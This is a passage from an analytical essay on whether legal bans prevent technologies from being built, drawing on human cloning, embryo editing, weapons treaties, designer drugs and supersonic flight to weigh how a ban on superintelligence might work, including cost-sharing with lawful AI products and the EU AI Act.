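In 1996 researchers at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The following year President Bill Clinton prohibited federal funding for human cloning research, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The prohibition covered only public money, so private researchers could continue. Most countries later banned reproductive cloning, which means making a baby with the same genes as an existing person.

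Karpf read through back issues of the technology magazine WIRED and found its writers arguing between 1997 and 2002 that human cloning was inevitable. The March 1998 cover showed a fictional cloned girl born in 1999. In February 2001, the magazine announced on its cover that someone would clone a human within 12 months. Michael Bishop, president of the cloning company Infigen, told the magazine that somebody had surely started already, because it was "too bloody easy". Infigen lost a patent dispute in 2003 and shut down.

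The most public attempt at human cloning came from Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious movement. Clonaid advertised cloning for up to $200,000, according to Deseret News' *Former W. Va. legislator says he's dropped effort to clone dead son*. One customer, Mark Hunt, a lawyer whose ten-month-old son had died after heart surgery, spent less than $500,000 on equipment and a laboratory in a former high school in West Virginia.

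In March 2001 Clonaid said that it would clone a human within weeks, according to CNN's *Controversial Cloners Lose Principle Funding* (2001). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then inspected the laboratory, and Brigitte Boisselier, Clonaid's scientific director, agreed not to attempt cloning until its legality was settled. Hunt, who had been funding the work, withdrew his money in August, complaining that Boisselier had become "a press hog". The House of Representatives had voted for a ban a few days earlier, but the Senate hadn't acted, so the FDA inspection had stopped the American work before Congress passed any law against it.

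Boisselier insisted that month that there was "huge demand" and cloning would go ahead, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Tell NAS They Will Proceed with Human Cloning*. By then Clonaid was working from the Bahamas. It later claimed that a cloned baby had been born on 26 December 2002, but scientists didn't believe it. About a week later, Clonaid's chief executive said the mother was wavering over the DNA sample that could have proved the claim, NPR (2003) reported.

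### Was it the institutions or the customers?

Karpf thinks predictions of human cloning failed because the people who made them misunderstood how research works. A scientist needs a laboratory, equipment, colleagues who check his errors, and years of funding, but they imagined a lone genius with a rich patron. WIRED's fictional team at the University of Pennsylvania would have had to lie to its ethics board and falsify its annual reports. If the university had found out, it would have fired everyone involved, and the junior researchers would never have worked in science again. The team would have taken that risk for a procedure that had needed 277 tries to produce one sheep.

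Sandberg thinks the restriction succeeded "simply because the demand for the technology is very low", but he offers no survey or sales figures to support this.

In terms of the builder's calculation, Karpf is saying that F was high and the chance of success, q, was low, while Sandberg is saying that V was low. Either would have been enough to keep qV below F without a ban, though Karpf's obstacles come partly from the law, since universities enforce it on their own staff. Tegmark's account, in which cloning would have made enormous sums, can be right only if Sandberg is wrong.

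Dolly's failure rate suggests how much human cloning would have cost. Each try used one egg, and a fertility clinic typically gets 10 to 20 eggs from a woman per collection. If human cloning had worked as often as it did with Dolly, one birth would have taken the eggs from 14 to 28 collections. At a hypothetical $10,000 per collection, the eggs alone would have cost $140,000 to $280,000, while Clonaid was asking at most $200,000. This estimate excludes the surrogate mothers, the miscarriages and the risk of a badly deformed child.

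Hunt's story fits Karpf's explanation slightly better. He had the money and badly wanted a clone, and an FDA official described his laboratory's equipment as state of the art, according to Cult Education Institute's *For Clonaid, a Trail of Unproven Claims*. But he lacked a research team that anyone trusted. Still, one grieving father isn't a market, and Boisselier, as a seller, had every reason to exaggerate demand. If thousands of people like Hunt had existed, their money might have paid for a proper institute somewhere without a ban.

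Three kinds of evidence would help separate the explanations. Waiting lists and paid deposits would show how many people wanted a clone at a given price. Countries that never banned cloning would show whether anyone offers it when it is legal. The best test would come if animal research made cloning safe and cheap. If clinics in permissive countries then found hardly any buyers, Sandberg would have been right about demand.

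Disgust makes it harder to tell whether a ban kept a technology from being built. It puts off customers and scientists, and it also leads politicians to pass bans, so a technology that disgusts people will tend to be both banned and unbuilt even if the ban has no effect.

### Editing embryos

Embryo editing is a harder test for bans because more people seem to want it. Scientists change the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the child doesn't inherit a disease and can't pass it on. Some supporters also hope to use it to raise intelligence.

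In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used the editing tool CRISPR to make the first gene-edited babies. He Jiankui then spent three years in prison, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Because the punishment came after the births, it could only discourage later attempts.

Henry Greely, a Stanford professor who wrote a book about He Jiankui's embryo editing, says that "hundreds, if not thousands, of scientists" could have done the same experiment if they had had "the money and stupidity" (Financial Times, *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet*, 2026). Greely thinks He Jiankui wasn't even qualified, because he had no expertise in human reproduction, genetics or genome editing. If 500 people were capable of it and one went ahead, 99.8 per cent held back. That's a good result for embryo editing,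 since a handful of edited children are no threat to anyone else, but the same record would be a complete failure for a technology that is catastrophic once built.

Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in the United States, and Congress forbids the FDA even to consider experiments that would do so. Britain and many other countries also outlaw it, according to The Independent. The American ban doesn't cover laboratory research, so companies can still edit embryos there with private money, and several have raised such funding since 2025.

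Preventive, an embryo-editing company in San Francisco, has raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Business Standard (2025) reported that the company says it won't start human trials until it has established that editing is safe, and that it has looked at working in the United Arab Emirates. A Wall Street Journal reporter told KQED that embryo editing is legal there.

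Scientists at Origin Genomics in New York take stem cells from donated embryos and test which editing tools can safely correct a genetic defect. Cathy Tie, its chief executive, hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift the ban on the FDA.

Two other companies have already shut down. Bootstrap Bio, a Californian start-up, was looking for investors in June 2025, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). It closed at the end of that year because it couldn't raise enough money. Manhattan Genomics, which Tie co-founded before Origin, broke up when its founders quarrelled about where to run the business. Its investors got their money back, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026).

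The law played some part in this shortage of money. Eriona Hysolli, Manhattan's other founder, says uncertainty about regulation may discourage investment. A partner at the venture capital firm LongGame Ventures said the firm was unwilling to invest in embryo editing for now because of ethical questions. But Chase Denecke, who founded Bootstrap Bio, also blamed investors' ignorance, saying few understood the technology or how it would reach the market.

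Preventive's $30 million is a small sum for developing embryo editing, about 3 or 4 per cent of the cost that Dubois and colleagues cite for developing a new drug. The comparison is rough because an edited embryo isn't a drug, but a company would still need long and careful trials before many parents trusted it.

The companies also promise low prices. Supporters expect editing to eventually cost about $5,000 an embryo, while gene therapy for a living patient can cost $2 million or more. Even if a company kept all $5,000 as profit, it would need to edit 6,000 embryos to earn back $30 million. A secret clinic would struggle to find that many customers, so the business depends on a change in the law or on parents who travel abroad. Denecke expects the earliest customers to be couples who go to countries with looser rules on fertility treatment.

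Demand for embryo editing to prevent disease may be smaller than it looks, because many parents can legally make several embryos by IVF, test them, and implant one without the mutation. Nicole and Asaf Ezra, a New York couple whom NPR interviewed, tried this because her family carries a mutation that leads to bowel cancer. They found one healthy embryo in several rounds of treatment, and she miscarried. They have since invested in Origin and given it three affected embryos for research. Editing would help couples like the Ezras a lot, but many others will find a healthy embryo and not need it. Screening is a poorer substitute for editing when parents want a cleverer child, since they can only choose among the embryos they have. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, suspects that these companies are really after "baby improvement". Tie denies that this is Origin's aim.

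Technical difficulty alone could explain why no company has yet produced a baby from an edited embryo. Most scientists still think it's too early to try. But the methods are improving. In June 2026 a team at Columbia University reported making precise changes to human embryos without the chromosome damage that older CRISPR methods cause (Moran, 2026, *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome*). Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who used to edit embryos at Oregon Health & Science University, said in Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* that in six years in the field he had seen no sign of anyone pushing it towards clinics, until several companies suddenly appeared in 2025. The American ban was in force throughout. Investors probably funded these companies because they thought the science was close to working, though some may also have been betting on repeal.

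Private investors paid for development even though a ban on use was already in place, which counts against the argument that a ban removes the market incentive. They accepted the risk because the amounts were small for them and because they could imagine selling the result legally somewhere, someday. Advocates of a ban can take some comfort that one company ran out of money and the remaining ones are far from a product.

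### Blinding lasers and weather weapons

Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before any army used it. In October 1995 they agreed a protocol, in force since July 1998, that prohibits the use of laser weapons meant to cause blindness. The International Committee of the Red Cross said at the time that production of these weapons "appeared imminent". It said the previous time states had banned a weapon of military interest before its use in battle was in 1868, when they outlawed exploding bullets.

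If production of blinding lasers was imminent, somebody wanted the weapon and knew how to make it, which makes this ban a better example of success than the ban on cloning. Sandberg thinks overall interest in blinding lasers appears low, but he is describing the period after the ban, which may be partly responsible for the low interest. Armies also had other ways to stop an enemy soldier, including some they considered lawful. They went on to develop lasers that temporarily dazzle people or blind equipment, and Sandberg thinks these may partly circumvent the protocol.

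A 1977 convention against military weather modification looks equally successful but probably deserves much less credit. The United States had tried seeding clouds during the Vietnam War, but the method was weak and unreliable. Nobody has since found a militarily useful way to control the weather, so armies have had little reason to break the ban.

Neither case tells us much about profit. The customers for such weapons are governments, which made the rules themselves and can change them.

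### Sandberg's conditions

Sandberg compared nearly twenty attempts to restrict technologies and looked for a pattern. He thinks bans can work when:

- the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious;
- nobody, or only a few people, want it;
- there is a single point of decision and enforcement.

Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small, hard-to-monitor places, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when many regulators, developers and customers are involved.

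Cloning met only one of these conditions for success. Hunt's laboratory fitted into a disused school, and dozens of governments made their own rules, so Sandberg's explanation depends entirely on low demand. But he seems to infer that demand is low largely from the fact that nobody has cloned anyone, which is the fact he is trying to explain. Independent evidence that demand is low would make his explanation much stronger.

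Some of his other successes involve products that people did want. The music industry kept high-quality digital tape recorders away from ordinary consumers, and the European Union's restrictions have strongly limited genetically modified crops. So the selection problem can't explain every success. In both cases, though, buyers had alternatives, since consumers could listen to CDs and farmers could plant ordinary seed.

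A superintelligence built with today's methods would meet Sandberg's infrastructure condition because it would need huge datacenters. It would fail the demand condition because companies already compete to sell AI to as many people as they can. It also has no single point of decision, although the few firms that make advanced chips come closer to one than anything in cloning did.

Sandberg is pessimistic about the most dangerous technologies. "None of the bans have been watertight," he writes, and he expects somebody to develop "lightweight" deadly technologies sooner or later, whatever the law. Any large group contains a few outliers, and one of them may be enough to develop such a technology.

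### Is the course of technology fixed?

His worry comes from what Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, society can reach some capabilities sooner by funding them, but it will reach the neglected ones too, because general progress will open another route or make the obvious one so easy that "even a tiny effort" succeeds.

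A ban that relies on high development costs will stop working if those costs keep falling. If the development cost F halves every two years, a $5 billion project costs less than $5 million after twenty years, and a single enthusiast could pay for it without selling anything. The ban would have stopped working long before then.

Bostrom presents this as a conjecture. He says it would be false if some capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if people could develop an important technology but never did, even though research continued elsewhere. He adds that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it.

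Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed roughly which technologies humanity will develop, and in what order. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley. In their view, a ban can delay a technology but not prevent it.

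Much of the evidence that an invention usually doesn't depend on any one inventor comes from cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. These cases are weak evidence about bans, because no government was trying to stop anyone from smelting aluminium or making telephones.

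The paper argues more convincingly that people could easily give up nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. This argument fits what happened with CFCs and opium, and it implies that a ban on superintelligence will fail if superintelligence has no close lawful substitute.

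Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample". They reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They think a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages is different. They may well be right, but limiting the claim to such technologies leaves little in the historical record that could prove it wrong.

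Luke Drago, the co-founder of an AI company, argues in *Technocalvinism* that it is unfalsifiable to claim that any technology with a decisive advantage will eventually be built. If a technology arrives, people who hold this view can say that it offered a decisive advantage, and if it doesn't, they can say that it wasn't important or that its time will come. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although pushing a cart is easier than carrying a load. He also credits governments with making renewable energy competitive by paying for it before it was profitable.

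Drago's examples show that societies have some choice about what they develop and when, but not that a government can keep people away from something very profitable. Nobody had banned Aztec carts, and solar panel subsidies gave companies a reason to build, whereas a ban has to take one away. Kulveit's reply in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* is more relevant. He argues that Mechanize's founders treat humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent. A civilisation that learned to act together could choose its technologies deliberately. But this is a hope about future governments, and Kulveit accepts that humanity isn't yet very coordinated.

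The disagreement is partly about how long a ban must last. Barnett and colleagues say that bans "only delay the inevitable". That objection is strong against a permanent ban but weak against a thirty-year ban meant to give people time to learn to control the technology. Even on their account, cloning has already been delayed about that long.

When a banned technology stays unbuilt, sceptics of bans can decide afterwards that nobody wanted it, and advocates can decide that people did and the ban stopped them. Recording demand before the outcome is known would help settle the question. For cloning, the record consists of a few press interviews and one man's laboratory. For embryo editing it is already much better, because the investors, the sums and some of the would-be parents are known. If editing becomes safe, the bans stay in force, and no clinic anywhere is selling it ten years later,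 advocates of bans will have a far stronger precedent than cloning. Urnov, who opposes the embryo-editing companies, doesn't expect that outcome. He says it pains him, but he thinks nobody can stop them.

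## Legal products that pay for most of the forbidden one

Investors in embryo editing are funding laboratory work on a treatment that no American clinic can legally use, and they may never get their money back. A developer takes much less risk if it can sell a legal product that requires nearly the same work.

Suppose the firework firm also makes garden fountains, which the ban leaves legal. If £900,000 of the rocket's £1 million development cost goes on a workshop, test equipment and chemists that the fountains need anyway, developing the rocket costs only another £100,000. The firm dropped the rocket because £260,000 of illegal income couldn't cover £1 million, but it would cover £100,000.

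### What is left for the illegal builder to pay

Let s be the share of the development cost, F, that lawful sales pay for. The illegal builder has to cover only the rest, so he builds if

(1 − p)qW − pS > (1 − s)F

In the $5 billion example without enforcement, he expects an illegal profit of $1 billion. If lawful sales pay for 90 per cent of development, he must pay the remaining $0.5 billion, which leaves an expected net profit of $0.5 billion. The table gives the results for other shares, again assuming that F falls by two thirds a year.

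| Share of F that lawful sales pay for | Left to pay at the start | When illegal building begins to pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | After about 18 months |
| 50% | $2.5 billion | After about 10 months |
| 80% | $1 billion | Almost at once |
| 90% | $0.5 billion | From the first day |

The rival that had finished its rocket before the ban also had little left to pay, but its earlier spending was a one-time investment. Legal sales continue after the ban and pay for newer equipment and better methods every year.

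Enforcement can offset this cost sharing. With a $1 billion penalty, a chance of arrest above 25 per cent would make the project unprofitable again, even with 90 per cent of the cost shared. At a 50 per cent chance of arrest, the expected gain before development costs is still zero, so the project would not be profitable even if lawful sales had paid for all of its development.

The legal product may also compete with the forbidden one. A seller of illegal CFCs couldn't charge more than the price of the legal gas. Similarly, the builder of a forbidden machine can't charge much if a legal one does nearly the same job. If competition cut the builder's illegal profit from $2 billion to $0.8 billion, the expected profit would be only $0.4 billion, too little to cover even the last $0.5 billion of development.

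### What AI customers already pay for

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before it joined the stock exchange in November 2026. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from $2.6 billion a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. By the end of October its sales were running at $81 billion a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

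Most of Anthropic's computing doesn't directly serve its paying customers. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to run Claude for those customers. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

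Anthropic's sales covered about 96 per cent of its operating costs, including research, based on the half-year revenue of $16.3 billion and operating loss of $693 million reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the accounts, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand.

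The companies that own most of the data centres spend far more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026. The Financial Times put the quarter's total at $207 billion, most of it spent on chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

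Current sales don't cover all of that. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that those four companies and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. In a Bank of America survey that November, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the giant data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Spending on shared equipment could therefore shrink without any ban.

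A prohibited system could use much of what this money buys. Its builder would need chips, buildings, electricity and engineers who can run thousands of chips as one machine. The builder could reuse training data and research methods, and might start from a lawful model instead of training one from scratch. Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnerships, which cost $3.2 billion in the first half of the year, would be of little use. Some of the capital spending pays for ordinary cloud computing and, at Amazon, warehouses.

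Nobody knows what share of the cost of superintelligence this would cover, because nobody knows what the last step is. It may not be a separate step. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI systems to do the research that produces better AI. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. If he is right, lawful customers are already paying for research that could lead to superintelligence, though a company might automate much of its research without reaching superintelligence.

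However, Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, so a company in its position would have to turn customers away or give up other research to use shared equipment for a forbidden project. In the second quarter, Anthropic had $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. At that average, diverting $1 billion of computing to a secret project would mean giving up roughly $2 billion in sales.

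### A narrow ban or a broad one

A narrow ban would forbid superintelligence but let companies sell any AI short of it. The public would keep useful products, but the revenue from them would still fund the chips, staff and research that bring superintelligence closer.

Supporters of a narrow ban can reply that these companies have a lot to lose. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares, so the threat of dissolution should deter it even more than it would deter the $200 billion company in the earlier example.

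But that threat applies only to the company itself. An engineer could take what she has learned to an illegal project, and a thief who copied a lawful model would get the results of years of development at little expense, though both would still have to find the chips.

A broad ban would also forbid many of the systems that companies now sell, cutting off the money for the shared part. The ban might take a while to have its full effect. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed about $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year. The $131.7 billion it held in June, plus what it raised in November, would cover payments at that rate for a little over three years, even with no customers. That would also be plenty of time and money to finish a $5 billion machine.

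A broad ban would also leave chips idle, so using them for a secret project would no longer cost their owner any sales. A government that closed the legal market would therefore have to control the chips as well.

A broad ban would also face much more opposition. Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year, Khaleej Times reported. Amazon and Google together own 28.4 per cent of the company, and the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees much of the debt that pays for Anthropic's chips. When PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies in mid-2026, none planned to cut their AI budget. A broad ban would also lose the political advantage that PauseAI sees in leaving existing products alone.

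Some campaigners prefer a freeze, which would let companies keep selling today's systems but forbid them to train more capable ones. This might soften the industry's opposition. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had 66 cents of each dollar of revenue left after paying for serving its models, partner fees and marketing. It spent all of that and slightly more, mainly on research and development. If its rivals also had to stop developing new models, it could keep much of that money until competition brought prices down. But the freeze would leave rich companies with chips and expert staff, and much less lawful research to use them on.

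### Outcome, capability or inputs

How lawmakers define the forbidden system affects how much of the shared part stays funded under a ban. They can define it by the harm it might cause, what it can do, or the resources that go into it.

A corporate lawyer who supports banning AGI has criticised campaigners for defining it by a possible outcome, human extinction, because if the ban applies only after the harm has happened, nobody will be left to enforce it. The lawyer wants legislators to name the abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as a system's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or systematically deceive people. The lawyer's model is the work of nuclear inspectors, who treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb and don't have to predict a war.

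This criticism is right about a law that punishes people only after the harm has happened, but a law can forbid people to create a risk. Drink-driving laws punish drivers who haven't hit anybody. They work because a breathalyser can measure alcohol, but there is no instrument for measuring the chance that an AI system will kill everyone.

Critics of the lawyer's argument replied that few serious proposals rely on outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, would bar anyone from owning more than about eight of the most advanced chips without international monitoring. The lawyer conceded that the argument had been too broad and applied mostly to campaign language.

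Another reply was that a slogan needn't be a legal definition. Supporters of the American ban of 1994 campaigned against "assault weapons", and Congress then wrote a law that listed particular models, features and magazines holding more than ten rounds. But a precise definition can leave most of the danger legal if it targets the wrong things. Many of the listed features had little to do with how deadly a gun was, and powerful hunting rifles stayed legal.

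Courts also apply vague terms every day, such as "intent" in murder trials. The lawyer answers that society survives a wrong murder verdict but might not survive a wrong decision about superintelligence. The threat of prison makes people stay well within the law, while a company facing only a fine may do everything short of breaking it, as multinationals do when they avoid tax. The lawyer expects an AGI ban to rely on fines, following European product law, but the Sanders and Casar bill includes prison terms, so lawmakers may choose otherwise.

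A vague legal limit can even help if companies respect the regulator. A lawyer in Tokyo reports that Japan's tax authority is more willing than Western ones to punish schemes that obey the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. Companies can't tell exactly how far they may go, so they have reason to be careful. This approach only works if officials are competent and hard to bribe, and if companies can't take the work elsewhere.

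Defining the ban by capability, as Sobel's British bill does, would leave harmless systems legal but make it hard to judge whether unfinished ones are legal. Companies could also train their products to stay just below the limit, and sales of those products would pay for development up to that limit.

A limit on chips or training compute avoids that difficulty. It is also the only one of these definitions that directly restricts the shared equipment, whatever the company says the equipment is for. But it restricts harmless systems too.

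Someone else in the same debate proposed banning every system whose makers can't show that it is incapable of becoming AGI. A critic objected that a similar rule for nuclear weapons would ban a glass of tap water. The usual answer is to exempt whole classes of things known to be safe, such as anything built to a 1925 design, since nuclear weapons didn't exist then. Exempting existing AI models would work in much the same way and would amount to the freeze.

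### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers

The European Union has already banned some uses of AI, though not superintelligence. Article 5 of its AI Act covers certain manipulative, exploitative, social control and surveillance practices, according to Wiggin's *EU AI ACT*. It prohibits placing AI systems for these practices on the EU market, putting them into service or using them.

Placing a system on the market means making it available there for the first time, as Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains. Developers can't avoid Article 5 by giving their software away, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't apply to prohibited practices. Article 5 doesn't specify which kinds of company it binds, and according to an analysis published by PYMNTS, it applies to anyone who markets a prohibited system, not only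 its provider.

Development isn't one of the three acts, and the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. So a company that trained a prohibited system and kept it in the laboratory probably wouldn't break Article 5. But the company couldn't start using the system for the prohibited purpose, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

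A superintelligence ban of this kind would rule out lawful sales in Europe, as the market argument requires. But it would still let companies use income from other products to develop superintelligence.

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of $81 billion could therefore be fined up to about $5.7 billion. It might still take the risk if it expected superintelligence to earn far more.

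It is too early to say how well Article 5 deters anyone. The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. This could be because companies complied or because officials didn't look hard for violations.

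### Drugs redesigned to stay legal

Drug makers have evaded precise legal definitions for decades. When a law lists each forbidden substance, a chemist can alter a listed drug slightly and sell the result until the government adds it to the list. He already has a laboratory, suppliers and customers, so he pays only for the alteration.

European laboratories and police reported 50 new psychoactive substances for the first time in 2025, according to Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe*. The EU's drugs agency (EUDA) now monitors 1,050 such substances. That total has built up over many years and doesn't show how much of each substance people buy. Chemists also may not have designed all of them to avoid a ban. But EUDA's *New psychoactive substances* (2026) confirms that new compounds still appear every year, so listing the old ones hasn't ended the supply.

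Several governments have tried to ban altered versions of drugs in advance. A 1986 US law treats a substance as a forbidden drug if it is substantially similar to a listed one in structure and effect and the seller intends people to consume it. Sellers responded by labelling their packets "not for human consumption". In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must also prove the defendant knew enough about the substance, for instance that it was a controlled drug or that it had the features that brought it under the law.

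This approach would be hard to apply to superintelligence. A court can compare a new drug with a listed one because the listed one exists, but nobody has built a superintelligence to compare a new AI system with. A law could forbid systems similar to the most advanced ones now on sale, but that would be much closer to a broad ban.

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 forbids people to make or supply almost anything that affects the mind when they know, or should know, that someone will probably consume it for that effect. This wording is so broad that Parliament had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. A ban on AI with equally broad wording would also need exemptions for products that people want to keep, and sales of those products could continue to fund the technology they share with the banned AI.

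## Bans in one country and bans expected to end

A company that can't sell its product in one country can sometimes sell it in another, or it can wait for the law to change. Embryo-editing companies are considering both. Either way, the company can expect some lawful profit despite the ban, and the calculation so far has left that profit out.

### Selling in other countries

Let a be the share of the lawful profit, V, that a builder can still earn in countries without the ban. Leaving illegal sales aside, he builds if

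qaV > F

In the $5 billion example, qV was $20 billion, so building is profitable once a exceeds 25 per cent. If the country with the ban accounts for 60 per cent of the market, the builder can still expect $8 billion from the other 40 per cent, so he goes ahead. The ban would have to cover more than three quarters of the market to make the project unprofitable.

If the ban covers only sale or use, as Article 5 of the EU's AI Act does, the builder can stay where he is and export. If it also covers development, he has to move, which raises F. In this example, he would give up only if moving cost him at least $3 billion.

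### Waiting for repeal

Suppose instead that every country bans the machine, but there is a 10 per cent chance that governments will soon repeal the bans and reopen the $40 billion market. A company that waited for repeal would still have to spend $5 billion for an even chance of success, so the project would then be worth $15 billion. A 10 per cent chance of that is worth $1.5 billion now.

The company could justify spending up to $1.5 billion on preparation if it were certain to win the market by preparing and certain to lose it to a rival otherwise. More realistically, preparation might raise its chance of coming first from 20 to 40 per cent, which would be worth $300 million. That would employ 200 engineers at $500,000 a year for three years. They could work on related products that are still legal, but if their research also made the banned machine cheaper to finish, it would help anyone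 who planned to build it before the ban ended.

For a ban with no set end, h is the chance of repeal in any one year and r is the yearly return investors could earn elsewhere. The chance that repeal comes in year t is h(1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹, and a dollar received then is worth 1/(1 + r)ᵗ today. Multiplying the two and summing over all years gives h/(r + h), today's value of a dollar received on repeal. The table uses a return of 10 per cent.

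| Yearly chance of repeal, h | Chance of repeal within ten years | Value today of a project worth $15 billion on repeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | $1.4 billion |
| 2% | 18% | $2.5 billion |
| 5% | 40% | $5 billion |
| 10% | 65% | $7.5 billion |

Foreign sales and hopes of repeal can also add up. A builder who develops the machine straight away, sells it abroad at once and sells it at home after repeal goes ahead if

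q[a + (1 − a)h/(r + h)]V > F

If 10 per cent of the market is abroad and the ban has a 2 per cent chance of repeal each year, the bracket comes to 25 per cent and he just breaks even. Neither would be enough alone, since foreign sales would bring an expected $2 billion and the chance of repeal would be worth $3.3 billion.

### Supersonic flight

Since 1973 the United States has banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over its land without special permission. The ban covers use, so companies may still design, build and sell supersonic aircraft. Airlines may also fly them faster than sound over the ocean, as long as no sonic boom reaches the American coast.

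A supersonic plane trails a shock wave, which people hear as a boom all along its route. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for six months. Residents filed more than 5,000 claims for damage, and the share who said they could live with the booms fell from 91 to 73 per cent, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*

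Congress stopped paying for the American supersonic airliner in 1971, before the FAA made any rule, so the ban can't explain why the United States never built one. Economists already doubted that the plane would ever make money, but noise also hurt the project, because campaigners against sonic booms had helped to turn Congress against it.

Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. It crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, but the American ban kept it mostly to ocean routes, Popular Science reports. An airline couldn't fly it at full speed between New York and Los Angeles, for example.

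Concorde also burned far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet and was very loud at take-off, so it is hard to say how many more Concordes airlines would have ordered without the ban. The two airlines that ran it, British Airways and Air France, were state-owned, so their decisions are also a poor guide to what private investors would have done.

Private companies began working on supersonic aircraft again while the ban was still in force. On 10 February 2025 Boom Supersonic flew a test plane faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground, according to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). President Trump ordered the FAA to lift the ban four months later. Another company, Hermeus, received permission for supersonic tests in 2026, according to the FAA's *Petition for Authorization To Exceed Mach 1* (2026).

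Their investors had some reason to expect the ban to change. When the FAA introduced it, the agency said that planes might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and in 2018 Congress told the agency to take the lead on rules for such aircraft. But the companies could hope to sell planes for ocean routes too. Military demand has also driven investment in very fast aircraft, according to The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). Private money can return before a ban ends, but the expectation of repeal may explain only part of the investment in this case.

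Companies can also make repeal more likely. The FAA cites Boom's flight as evidence that a complete ban is no longer appropriate, and it held eight meetings with manufacturers and trade associations before proposing a new rule. In the model, h therefore depends partly on what companies spend on test flights or lobbying.

Trump's order of June 2025 gave the FAA until 3 December to repeal the ban. The agency published its proposal seven months late, on 2 July 2026. Under the proposal, airlines could fly at any speed if the boom on the ground stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about an eighteenth of the pressure from Concorde's boom. Pilots can stay below that limit in the right weather by choosing a height and speed at which the atmosphere bends the boom back upwards.

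The FAA's proposal to allow civil supersonic flights over land doesn't yet clear the way for commercial service. Manufacturers also need noise limits for take-off and landing, which the FAA planned to propose later in 2026. The agency aims to finish both sets of rules by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in March that would require the FAA to allow boomless flights. The bill was still waiting for the Senate in July, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

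### Would an AI pause send the work abroad?

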